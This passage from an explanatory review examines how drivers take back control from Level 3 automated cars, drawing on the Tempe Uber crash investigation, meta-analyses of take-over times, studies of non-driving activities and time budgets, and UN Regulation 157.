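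The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about Level 3, because the experiment simulated Level 2. Louw and colleagues gave drivers a reason to look at the road, told them in writing that the automation would fail, and made it fail every one to three minutes. Drivers learned to expect failures, and their response times fell from 2.21 seconds at the first to 1.57 seconds at the third. A Level 3 user might encounter one silent failure in years, while watching a film. Experiments with people who are allowed to look away and have no reason to expect a failure are hard to find. Such an experiment would need a great many participants, because each could experience only one unannounced failure, after a long uneventful drive.

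At least one manufacturer does not rule out silent failures at Level 3. The US television programme Good Morning America reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about automated car safety, found a warning in the British user manual for Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. The manual says that in rare cases the system "may not respond to contact from other road users" and so may not request a take-over. A user would feel a hard knock from another car and could act on it, but might well miss a light scrape.

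### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental automation, which did all of the driving on a fixed route while an operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and step in. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report, gives an unusually exact account of where the operator was looking, because a camera faced the driver's seat.

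The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same road. In about the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times.

The automation first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had designed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while it checked the hazard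 or the operator took over, and to give no alert during that second. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

For the operator, this was a silent failure. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It attributed the operator's looks at the phone to automation complacency, the habit of relying on a system that usually works. The operator had driven this route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had also removed the second operator who used to ride along, and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained.

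The case clearly shows how an activity competes with the road for attention. But the operator's job was to monitor, and a Level 3 user's is not, so someone who did the same in a Level 3 car would have broken no rule in J3016. The operator was fairly watchful compared with the people in the Gothenburg study, looking at the phone for a third of the time, whereas they looked away from the road for more than half of it. The operator looked back and forth about every eight seconds, and the critical look away lasted about five. In the simulator, even the drivers who looked up most often had a longest look away of nearly nine seconds in a single minute.

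## Which activities harm the take-over, and when doing nothing is worse

Carmakers can choose which activities a Level 3 car offers on its own screen, though they can do little about how often a person looks up from a film. Lawmakers can ban other activities. Both need to know which activities make a take-over slower or more dangerous. Researchers mostly agree that holding something does harm. They disagree about activities that occupy only the eyes or the mind, and some argue that doing nothing is worse, because boredom makes people sleepy.

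### Seconds added

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car, and 62 of the mean times came from Level 2 systems.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted one mean from the other where an experiment had two conditions that differed in one respect. They then averaged these differences across experiments, giving large and small studies equal weight.

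| Comparison | Average change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with nothing to do (five studies or fewer) | +1.19 s |
| Traffic around the car, against none (five studies or fewer) | +0.49 s |
| Visual activity with free hands, against nothing to do | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over, against the first | −1.00 s |

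Listening activities and activities that load the memory had no clear effect. The last row affects how to read all the others, because one earlier take-over changes take-over time nearly as much as holding a phone does. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, most published times come from people who had practised. An owner will probably take longer to respond to a first real request.

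Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single model to all 520 take-over times, to allow for differences between studies in urgency, traffic and the type of request. The model predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time. Its baseline is an urgent Level 3 take-over by a driver with a visual activity and free hands, which takes 2.15 seconds. Holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, which multiplies the time by e^0.231, or 1.26, and raises it to 2.71 seconds. Without urgency the baseline is 3.43 seconds, so holding a device adds 0.9 seconds instead of 0.56. Removing the visual activity from the urgent baseline shortens the take-over by only 0.2 seconds.

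The two methods differ on how much a handheld device slows the take-over, with estimates from about half a second to 1.3 seconds. In both, the delay is roughly three to five times that from a visual activity that leaves the hands free.

### Why the hands stand out

A driver holding something has to put it down before steering. Zhang and colleagues found in an experiment on the separate steps of a take-over that moving the arms from the activity to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. The delay grew with the distance the arms had to move.

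Jarosch, Gold and colleagues review experiments that compare activities more closely in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. The reviewers all worked for carmakers or the supplier Bosch, so they had a commercial interest in the findings, but they report harm where they find it. The table shows results they collected from experiments by Zeeb, by Marberger, and by Eriksson and Stanton.

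| Experiment | Slower condition | Faster condition |
|---|---|---|
| Zeeb, take-over by steering | Reading on a tablet in the hand, 2.8 s | Reading on a mounted tablet, 2.25 s |
| Zeeb, take-over by braking | Reading on a tablet in the hand, 3.1 s | Reading on a mounted tablet, 2.9 s |
| Marberger, real road, no hazard | Reading a print magazine, 5.0 s | Tetris on a mounted touchscreen, 3.5 s |
| Marberger, real road, no hazard | Searching a bag on the back seat, 5.1 s | Other activities, about 3 to 3.6 s |
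| Eriksson and Stanton, simulator, no hazard (medians) | Reading a print magazine, 6.1 s | Nothing, 4.6 s |

Zeeb's comparison best isolates the effect of holding a device, because people read on a tablet in both conditions and only the mounting changed. Drivers holding the tablet were 0.55 seconds slower when they had to steer and 0.2 seconds slower when they had to brake. In another simulator experiment, by Gold, Berisha and Bengler, drivers whose hands were in a bag, feeling for shapes, took about 0.7 seconds longer to change lane than drivers with nothing to do. There was no such delay when they had to stop behind a broken-down car. Holding a device leaves the foot free to brake, so it is most dangerous when the driver has to steer to avoid a hazard.

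Shi and Bengler found that people took over soonest after playing Tetris, but their experiment could not rule out that the difference came from what people were doing with their hands. In Marberger's comparison, Tetris players also took over faster than magazine readers. Marberger attributes the whole gap to the hands, since reading and playing made similar mental demands.

The gaps were larger when nothing was urgent. Jarosch and colleagues think this is because everybody hurries in an emergency, which reduces the differences. If so, using a phone could still be harmful in an emergency, because people may make up the lost time by steering or braking before they have understood the scene.

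### Activities for the eyes and the mind

Evidence that visual activities harm the take-over is weaker and less consistent when the driver's hands are free. In Marberger's road experiment, people playing Tetris on the mounted screen looked at the road two seconds later than people listening to an audiobook, but they were no slower to touch the wheel or switch the system off. Jarosch and colleagues conclude that a screen near the windscreen allows quick glances back at the road and suits Level 3 better than a device lower down.

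Studies of mental load have variously found harm, benefit and no effect. Gold had drivers play a spoken game of twenty questions and then gave them seven seconds to take over. These drivers looked around less, a sign that the game occupied their minds, but they took over no later and no worse than drivers without a game. Neubauer and colleagues found that drivers who were on the phone braked sooner than drivers who were doing nothing. Radlmayr and colleagues compared a memory task, in which people recalled what they had heard two items earlier, with a search for shapes on a screen. Take-over times were similar, and although the search led to more collisions, Radlmayr concluded that a demanding mental task can harm the take-over about as much as a visual one.

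Jarosch and colleagues suggest that the findings are mixed because a mentally demanding activity may stop people from working out what the traffic is doing but may also keep them awake. Which effect is stronger would then depend on the activity, the length of the drive and the person.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) pooled 51 experiments from 48 of the 8,446 articles found in its search. Shi and Bengler note that it covered only Level 3, while Zhang and colleagues included Level 2. The review examined the timing and quality of take-overs and found that non-driving activities worsened them, especially activities that draw on the same mental resources as driving.

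This supports Wickens's account but seems to contradict Shi and Bengler's pooled analysis, where activities unlike driving led to slightly slower take-overs. The two findings may be compatible. In most experiments, the activities that overlap with driving involve a screen and busy fingers, while the alternative is something to listen to. The overlapping activities would do worse under any theory, because they also take the eyes off the road and give the hands something to finish. Shi and Bengler's effect was tiny, so a small bias in the choice of activities could have produced it. Weaver and DeLucia's result is the safer guide for deciding what to allow in a car.

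Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cover 143 papers from 2016 to 2024 in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and report that researchers still have no consensus on how non-driving activities affect take-over time. Their rule of thumb is that complex activities lengthen it more, and they class phone calls and answering questions as adding more time than reading and watching videos. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since reading is visual and often handheld, while calls showed no clear effect. One reason for the disagreement may be that complexity depends on the person. Wu and colleagues note that someone very used to a difficult activity may find it easy.

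### A quick take-over can be a bad one

The pooled times above don't measure how well people drove after taking over. A second experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, which Jarosch and colleagues also review, measured both take-over time and lane keeping. Drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news on a fixed display took over as fast as drivers with nothing to do, but kept their lane less well. Drivers who had been writing an e-mail on the same display did as well as the idle group on both measures.

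The reverse also happens. On Shi and Bengler's test track, the choice of activity affected take-over times but had no reliable effect on how harshly people drove. Zhang and colleagues report that in several experiments, people under high mental load or short of time responded fast and then braked or swerved dangerously. A short take-over time can be a sign of danger, since people hurry most when a crash is close.

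Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) found the same mismatch on a larger scale in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. They collected 150 mean take-over times from 36 simulator papers published between 2015 and May 2020. An algorithm sorted these results into four groups based on how similar the studies were in simulator, activity, time budget, participants and journal ranking. Two of the groups had almost the same take-over times but very different crash rates.

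| | Group with more crashes | Group with fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Results from drivers who had to do an activity | 70% | 51% |
| Results from drivers with no activity | 6% | 32% |
| Mean time budget | 6.7 s | 5.8 s |
| Mean take-over time | 2.54 s | 2.64 s |
| Mean crash rate | 15.4% | 1.7% |

Soares and colleagues connect the higher crash rate with the greater share of compulsory activities and with more demanding experiments. The drivers in that group crashed more often even though they had slightly more time. But the two crash rates are based on only ten and eight results, and the algorithm did not control for any other differences. Researchers who want to study crashes stage worse hazards, and they may also be the ones who make an activity compulsory. The comparison is good evidence that situations with equal take-over times can be unequally dangerous, but much weaker evidence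 of how much of the danger comes from the activity.

In *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving*, Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted crashes in a driving simulator under four conditions. Forty people aged 20 to 43 travelled on a simulated motorway at 90 km/h, and each met 16 different hazards, with an average of 4.2 seconds to brake or change lane. Every driver went through all four conditions: watching the road without a take-over request, watching the road with one, playing a timed word game that involved picking out infinitive verbs on a touchpad fixed to the dashboard, and lying back at 40 degrees with their eyes closed.

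| Condition | Collisions | Approximate share of take-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, with a request | 24 | 15% |
| Word game, with a request | 27 | 17% |
| Reclined with eyes closed, with a request | 40 | 25% |
| Watching, without a request | 48 | 30% |

Drivers who played the game crashed hardly more often than those who watched the road, although the players had no time to look up. Among drivers who were watching, those who had to spot the hazard themselves crashed twice as often as those who got a take-over request. A good request therefore mattered more than whether the driver had been playing. The game was on a fixed touchpad, so nobody had to put anything down, and results might be quite different for drivers holding phones.

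Of the common measures of take-over performance, collisions in staged emergencies and the time left before a collision come closest to measuring safety on the road. Lane keeping matters when someone is in the next lane. The moment the hands touch the wheel is the least informative measure. But only eight of the 36 papers in Soares and colleagues' review gave crash figures, and four of those recorded no crashes. In *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 71 papers and excluded another 21 because they contained no objective measure of take-over quality.

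Average take-over times are also a weak guide to crashes, which come from the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who never reacts is usually left out of the average. They found that conditions with longer average times tended to have more spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are, but they do not think their data can support any estimate of crash risk.

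### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Much of the older evidence comes from motorways and from activities that the experimenter assigned. Newer experiments relax one or the other.

In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 drivers on simulated motorways and city streets. Before each take-over, the drivers listened to music, watched an entertainment video, or read news and summarised it aloud. On the motorway, take-over times were shortest after music and longest after the news. In the city, they were longest after the video and slightly shorter after the news. Drivers nevertheless rated the news the most distracting, and it kept their eyes off the road longest.

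Liu, Zhu and colleagues report the size of each difference as Cohen's *dz*, the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It was 0.68 for city against motorway, 0.50 for news against music, 0.33 for video against music and 0.09 for news against video. Each comparison included 12 or 13 people, after invalid data were removed. Multiplying *dz* by the square root of the number of people gives the *t* value of a simple paired test, which with 12 people must exceed 2.2 to count as reliable at the usual level. The city comparison reaches 2.4, but news against music reaches 1.7, so that difference could easily be chance. The setting mattered more than the activity here, though the experiment is too small to show by how much.

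In their Level 2 experiment, Azimi and colleagues also found that the type of hazard mattered more than the activity. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for a pedestrian than for a crashed vehicle. These results don't show that the activities are safe, but they suggest that a ranking of activities measured on an empty motorway may not hold in a city.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people in a simulator at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants were assigned one activity in some trials, and in others could choose among several and switch at any time. The table gives medians. Looks were counted over the last 20 seconds before the request, and ratings are on a scale up to 100.

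| | Assigned activity | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Different activities used | 1 | 2 |
| Looks at traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Share of looks that went to activities | 94.7% | 100% |
| Trust in the automation | 71 | 78 |
| Feeling ready to take over | 62 | 52 |

Drivers who could choose their activities were more absorbed, trusted the car more and felt less ready to take over. Their absorption was also more closely tied to collisions and sharp turning in the free-choice trials than in the assigned ones. Wang and colleagues found no such difference for reaction time, so an experiment that measured only reaction time would have missed the effect. They also found that the number of activities, the number of switches between them and the time since the last switch helped predict how the take-over went.

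These results are less certain than they look, because the main tests treat every take-over as a separate observation although all of them came from the same 32 people. The pattern is still worrying, because owners will be free to choose their activities. Most experiments assign one activity, so they may understate how far owners' attention will drift from the road.

Zeeb's doctoral research, which Jarosch and colleagues cite, found the opposite. People in a critical situation took over after 2.4 seconds when they had chosen the activity themselves and after 3 seconds when the experimenter had imposed the same kind of activity. People who choose to read, rather than having to, may take over faster because they feel free to stop. Wang's participants were doing several things at once, so they had more to stop doing.

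### Nothing to do

Idle users have nothing to put down or finish, and they had the best results in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. But the idle people in those experiments were usually awake, well briefed and only a few minutes into a drive. A commuter who has sat for most of an hour in a car that drives itself is in a different state. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because too many researchers had not reported them.

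Passive fatigue is tiredness that comes from having too little to do. Schömig and colleagues compared three groups over 15 minutes. One did nothing while the car drove, one drove by hand, and one played a quiz in the automated car. The first two grew clearly drowsier, while the quiz players stayed alert. Jarosch and colleagues used a quiz and a deliberately dull monitoring task in two further experiments, which had 25 and 50 minutes of automation.

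| Automated drive | Comparison | Result at the take-over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Quiz, against nothing or manual driving | No difference in quality |
| 25 minutes | Quiz, against dull monitoring | No difference in take-over time or in how people steered and braked |
| 50 minutes | Quiz, against dull monitoring | Quiz players looked at the road after 0.85 s instead of 1.18 s and braked after 1.71 s instead of 2.33 s |

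In the 50-minute experiment, four people in the dull condition and two quiz players hit the obstacle. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but at 120 km/h the 0.62-second delay in braking adds about 21 metres of travel. Sleepiness seems to build up well before it affects the take-over. In a 15-minute experiment, people can be drowsy and still cope, which would wrongly suggest that boredom does no harm.

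Other researchers have found the same pattern, though less clearly. Soares and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Bourrelly and colleagues in which people reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after a longer automated drive. They watched a video during the drive, so a film may not be enough to keep people alert. Bourrelly and colleagues suggest that more frequent take-overs would help, since each one seemed to remove the accumulated fatigue. In Level 2 automation, Naujoks and colleagues found that drowsiness harmed performance and that a low or moderate visual and mental load improved it in the riskiest situations.

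Feldhütter and colleagues expected one of their two conditions to tire people more, but found no meaningful difference between the conditions in how people took over. They think some participants refreshed themselves by resting briefly or even dozing off. That may be true, but it's an awkward argument for doing nothing at Level 3, where the user must stay receptive. In Gallouin and colleagues' experiment, people who lay back with their eyes closed had 50% more collisions than those playing the word game, although a few minutes was too short for them to become properly drowsy. Some of the increase must come from the reclined seat, since they had further to reach.

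The effect of non-driving activities may depend on the driver's age. Soares and colleagues report an experiment by a different Wu and colleagues with younger, middle-aged and older drivers. Activities kept the younger drivers awake without making their take-overs worse. For the older drivers, activities did not reduce drowsiness and made take-overs worse, especially when the activity was complex. Middle-aged drivers fell in between. However, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on take-over time, and suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more careful.

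### Whether the gain outweighs the loss

The 50-minute experiment gives the most direct answer, because the quiz players were still playing when the take-over request came. Their 0.62-second lead in braking therefore already accounts for any distraction from the quiz. On a long drive, an engaging activity can leave people better prepared than boredom does. No such lead appeared in drives of up to 25 minutes, and the simulated commute that Kinnear and colleagues describe was no longer than that. The case for an activity as a safety measure is weak on such a trip.

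The kind of activity matters as much as the length of the drive. In Zhang and colleagues' model, holding the device used for a visual activity, instead of mounting it, adds 0.56 seconds to an urgent take-over, which would erase nearly all of the quiz players' lead. This comparison across different experiments is rough, and it probably overstates the problem when the driver only needs to brake. If the driver has to steer, holding a phone could easily leave an alert driver no better off than a bored one.

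A quiz also differs from most of what people do in cars because it requires repeated answers. Watching a film requires none, and Bourrelly's participants slowed down even though they had a film to watch. Scrolling on a phone keeps the fingers busy, but the phone is in the hand, which is the worst place for it. On present evidence, the best candidate is an interactive activity on a fixed screen near the windscreen, which the car can stop when the driver has to take over. That recommendation rests on one long drive in which the alternative was a dull monitoring task. Drivers who can look out of the window, talk to a passenger or listen to the radio may be less bored, which would reduce the quiz's advantage.

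## How much time a safe take-over needs

Users need some seconds to return to driving, whatever they were doing, and carmakers have to decide how many to allow. Take-over times average about three seconds, so the legal minimum of ten seems ample. Critics think the average is the wrong figure and that safety depends on the slowest users, how much of the traffic users have taken in, and how steadily they drive afterwards.

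### Why ten seconds can look ample

Zhang and colleagues found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. A review of 25 papers in Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, found an average of 2.96 seconds, with take-over requests issued an average of 6.4 seconds in advance.

Experiments that varied the time budget also seem reassuring. Mok and colleagues (2015) had people watch a video and gave them two, five or eight seconds to take over before a road hazard. Most drivers coped with five or eight seconds, but few coped with two, according to the abstract reproduced by iMotions, a biosensor software company. Eriksson cites a study by Damböck and colleagues that found no significant difference between people who had eight seconds to take over and those who had been driving manually all along.

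But "most" is a low standard for a system that many people will use every day. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes 2.72 seconds as the generally accepted minimum to regain control safely. That figure is an average of averages, so many drivers need longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, warns that a time budget based on the mean can leave the slowest drivers too little time to avoid a hazard.

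### Five seconds against seven

Many experimenters give drivers seven seconds to take over, and they usually cite *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The experiment in that paper supports the seven-second figure less well than its popularity suggests.

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees, with an average age of 28, in a moving-base simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told participants that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task, which half did on a handheld tablet and half on the centre console. After about 14 minutes the car in front swerved aside, revealing an accident in the lane, and the take-over request sounded. Half of the participants had five seconds before impact and half had seven. Each participant met the accident only once. Another 17 people drove the same route manually and got no warning sound.

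| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Average strongest acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds braked about a second later than those given five and steered 1.4 seconds later, so they used at least half of the extra time before acting. They still responded better, braking less often, steering around the accident more often, and checking their mirrors and blind spot more. Three people in the five-second group stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

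Even with seven seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane. This had no consequences because the simulated middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues think that a car in the blind spot could have led to accidents in both groups. The drivers with seven seconds also braked or swerved about three times as hard as manual drivers with the same time, and twice as hard as manual drivers with only five. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Gold and colleagues conclude that automation still affects driving at seven seconds, which makes seven a doubtful standard for a safe take-over. The groups were small, and nobody in the automated groups was over 57.

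### Take-overs without a hazard

Most take-overs will probably be uneventful, such as when the motorway exit is near. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long people take when nothing forces them to hurry. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, and every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take control or hand it back. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. Participants read a magazine while the car drove on one drive and had nothing else to do on the other.

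| | Nothing to do | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median take-over time | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Width of the middle half of the times | 1.63 s | 2.39 s |
| Fastest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Drivers who were reading typically took longer to take over, but the slowest take-over, at 26 seconds, came from a driver who was not reading. That driver may have been waiting for a lorry to pass or may have seen no reason to hurry, so the result doesn't show that any driver needed 26 seconds.

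Such long times still matter for planning ordinary take-overs, because hurrying drivers can be dangerous. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press release about the experiment, Eriksson warns that a budget of around seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those reactions are acceptable to avoid a crash, but on a clear road they endanger other people. Stanton adds that designers should accommodate "the full range of response times" instead of the mean or median.

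Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test on two English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla, a Level 2 car. The drivers had no non-driving activity. Their median take-over time was 3.08 seconds, about a third less than in the simulator, but the slowest took 15.4 seconds. Real traffic seems to speed up the typical take-over, but some take-overs are still slow.

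### How long the driving takes to settle

All these times end when the user takes control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examines the minute that follows. It analyses the driving of 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. On one drive the automation switched itself off every six minutes. On another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. After each switch-off, drivers had to steer by hand for a minute.

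For the first ten seconds after taking back control, drivers made very few steering corrections. They then made a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road ahead when the automation switched off predictably, but their gaze wandered for up to 40 seconds when the switch-off was less predictable. A car at 70 mph travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

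Merat and colleagues suggest that 40 seconds might count as the "comfortable transition time" that US guidelines then asked for. The figure is hard to turn into a time budget, because the automation gave no advance request and the 40 seconds began when the driver already had control. Steering can also settle only once the driver is steering, so a longer warning cannot replace that period. A carmaker can, however, time the request so that an easy stretch of road follows the take-over and the driver has settled in before the lanes merge. The analysis also lacks a comparison with people who had driven manually throughout, so it shows when the steering stopped changing but not when it became normal.

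Some drivers never regain stable control after a take-over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. The paper also cites researchers who found stabilisation almost impossible in certain situations and would prefer the car to stop by itself, without asking the driver to take over.

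### What people do with extra seconds

A longer budget gives people time to look around, but it also lets them start later. The table shows the net effect in three experiments. The first two, by Shahini and colleagues (2023) and a team led by a different Wu (2024), are taken from Liang and colleagues' review. The third is Nagaraju and colleagues' guessing game with students. The last column is the budget minus the average take-over time.

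| Experiment | Time budgets | Average take-over times | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahini | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 s |
| Wu (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 s |
| Nagaraju | 15, 30 s | 9.8, 19.2 s | 5.2, 10.8 s |

When Shahini's drivers had five more seconds, they used about half a second of it, but the students used more than nine seconds of an extra fifteen. In the texting experiments, more people also went back to the phone when they had more time. Drivers still had more time left with longer budgets in all three experiments, which is probably why longer budgets tend to go with better driving.

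Liang and colleagues hypothesize an inverted U, in which take-overs improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then slowly get worse because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm or lose patience with it. They call for experiments to quantify this relationship.

There is some evidence that the benefit of extra time declines beyond a certain point. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, people who got two warnings took over faster when the warnings were five or seven seconds apart than when they were three or nine seconds apart. But Liang and colleagues also cite Yin and Pan (2020), who found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. An interval that is too long for one group may be comfortable for another, and the supposed decline has more to do with comfort and efficiency than with crashes.

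The review lists 11 experiments whose researchers recommend budgets of five to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested. The recommendations therefore reflect the researchers' choice of budgets to test as much as the time drivers need. By contrast, Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to a minute and judged ten seconds acceptable.

A single time budget may be the wrong goal. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 drivers seven seconds to steer around a collision at 100 km/h in empty, moderate or dense traffic. In denser traffic, the drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and were less satisfied with their performance. The researchers propose that the car should predict how long the driver will take to respond and add a buffer for the manoeuvre.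 Buffers of five to six seconds worked best.

That buffer is uncertain because the time budget was always seven seconds, so the drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds were those who had taken over within two. They may have driven better because they were quick or alert, and a slow driver might not do as well with the same buffer. Allowing a buffer is still sensible, but it leads to long budgets. A user who takes 14.6 seconds to take over, as the slowest person on the Aachen test track did, would need a budget of about 20 seconds.

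### Seconds as metres

A car at 130 km/h travels more than twice as far during the same delay as a car at 60 km/h.

| | Time | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Tetris and typing on the test track | 1.2 s | 20 m | 43 m |
| Legal minimum budget | 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Slowest take-over on the test track | 14.6 s | 243 m | 527 m |
| Slowest take-over in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator | 25.75 s | 429 m | 930 m |
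| Steering settles, in Merat and colleagues' simulator | 40 s | 667 m | 1,444 m |

These distances are not all dangerous, because the car is still driving itself for part of them. They become dangerous when a fixed obstacle, such as a blocked lane, lies ahead. Suppose the request comes *T* seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, the car keeps its speed *v* until the user acts, and the user can only brake. Stopping at a steady deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*) metres, so the user has to start braking within *T* − *v*/(2*a*) seconds of the request.

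With ten seconds' notice, a user who brakes at 3 m/s², about as hard as Gold's manual drivers reacted with five seconds, must start braking within 7.2 seconds at 60 km/h but within 4.0 seconds at 130 km/h. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would extend the limit at 130 km/h to 7.7 seconds. A magazine reader who took the median 6.06 seconds could stop gently in a traffic jam, but would have to brake at about 4.6 m/s² at 130 km/h. This is a pessimistic case, because most readers would hurry in a real emergency. Even so, ten seconds' notice leaves much less time to spare on an open motorway than in the slow traffic where Level 3 began.

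How much warning the car can give depends on why it needs the driver. Eriksson's thesis points out that cars can already use satellite positioning and online maps to identify exits and road works well ahead, so a short warning has no benefit in those cases. But the sensors first have to detect an accident hidden behind a lorry, and a ten-second warning at 130 km/h requires detecting it from 361 metres away.

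### Covering 99 users in 100

To set a time budget that 99 of 100 users could meet, a carmaker would need the distribution of individual take-over times for each activity and age group. The times would have to come from people facing their first request after a long automated drive in real traffic, all measured to the same endpoint. The data would also have to include people who never responded. Since people take over more slowly when they have more time, each budget would need its own set of measurements.

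Nobody seems to have published a complete estimate of how much time a safe take-over needs, and the partial estimates disagree. In Praetorius's simulation, based mostly on urgent take-overs, only 1.4 per cent of drivers were not in control after eight seconds. On the Aachen track, where nothing seemed urgent, eight of the 94 recorded take-overs (8.5 per cent) took longer than ten seconds.

The effect of age on take-over time is also unclear. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) in which older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people. In another, by Körber and colleagues (2016), older and younger people did not differ. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* covers ages 20 to 76 but has only 60 participants.

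Sixty people are far too few. A random sample of *n* people has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one of the slowest 1 per cent. For Eriksson and Stanton's 26 participants, that chance is 23 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 299 people. Testing 299 people for each combination of four activities and three age groups would take about 3,600 people, each taken by surprise once. That is about four-fifths of the total number of participants in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled.

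Researchers could estimate the slowest take-over times from a smaller sample by fitting a curve to it. Eriksson treats take-over times as log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For drivers who were reading, the median and the width of the middle half of the times imply a standard deviation of about 0.29 on the log scale. On that estimate, 99 per cent of them would take over within 6.06 × e^(2.33 × 0.29), or about 12 seconds. The same method gives 8.4 seconds for drivers with nothing to do.

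Yet the slowest reader took 21 seconds and the slowest idle driver nearly 26, in samples of roughly 300 take-overs each. A curve like this would almost never produce the idle driver's time. The curve may be too narrow because the published spread describes each person's typical time instead of single take-overs. The slowest take-overs may also have separate causes, such as a driver missing the request or deciding to wait.

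## Whether rules and vehicle design can contain the risk

Some drivers in the experiments needed more than 20 seconds to take over, and a driver who has fallen ill may never take over, so no time budget is long enough for everyone. The case for Level 3 therefore depends on the car continuing to drive while it waits, checking that someone is there to respond, and stopping by itself if nobody does.

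*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires cars to meet these conditions for approval. The version that took effect in January 2023 covers systems that drive at up to 130 km/h (originally 60 km/h) on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier separating opposing traffic.

### From the request to a standstill

A take-over request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds the car must escalate the request and include a signal the driver can feel. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.

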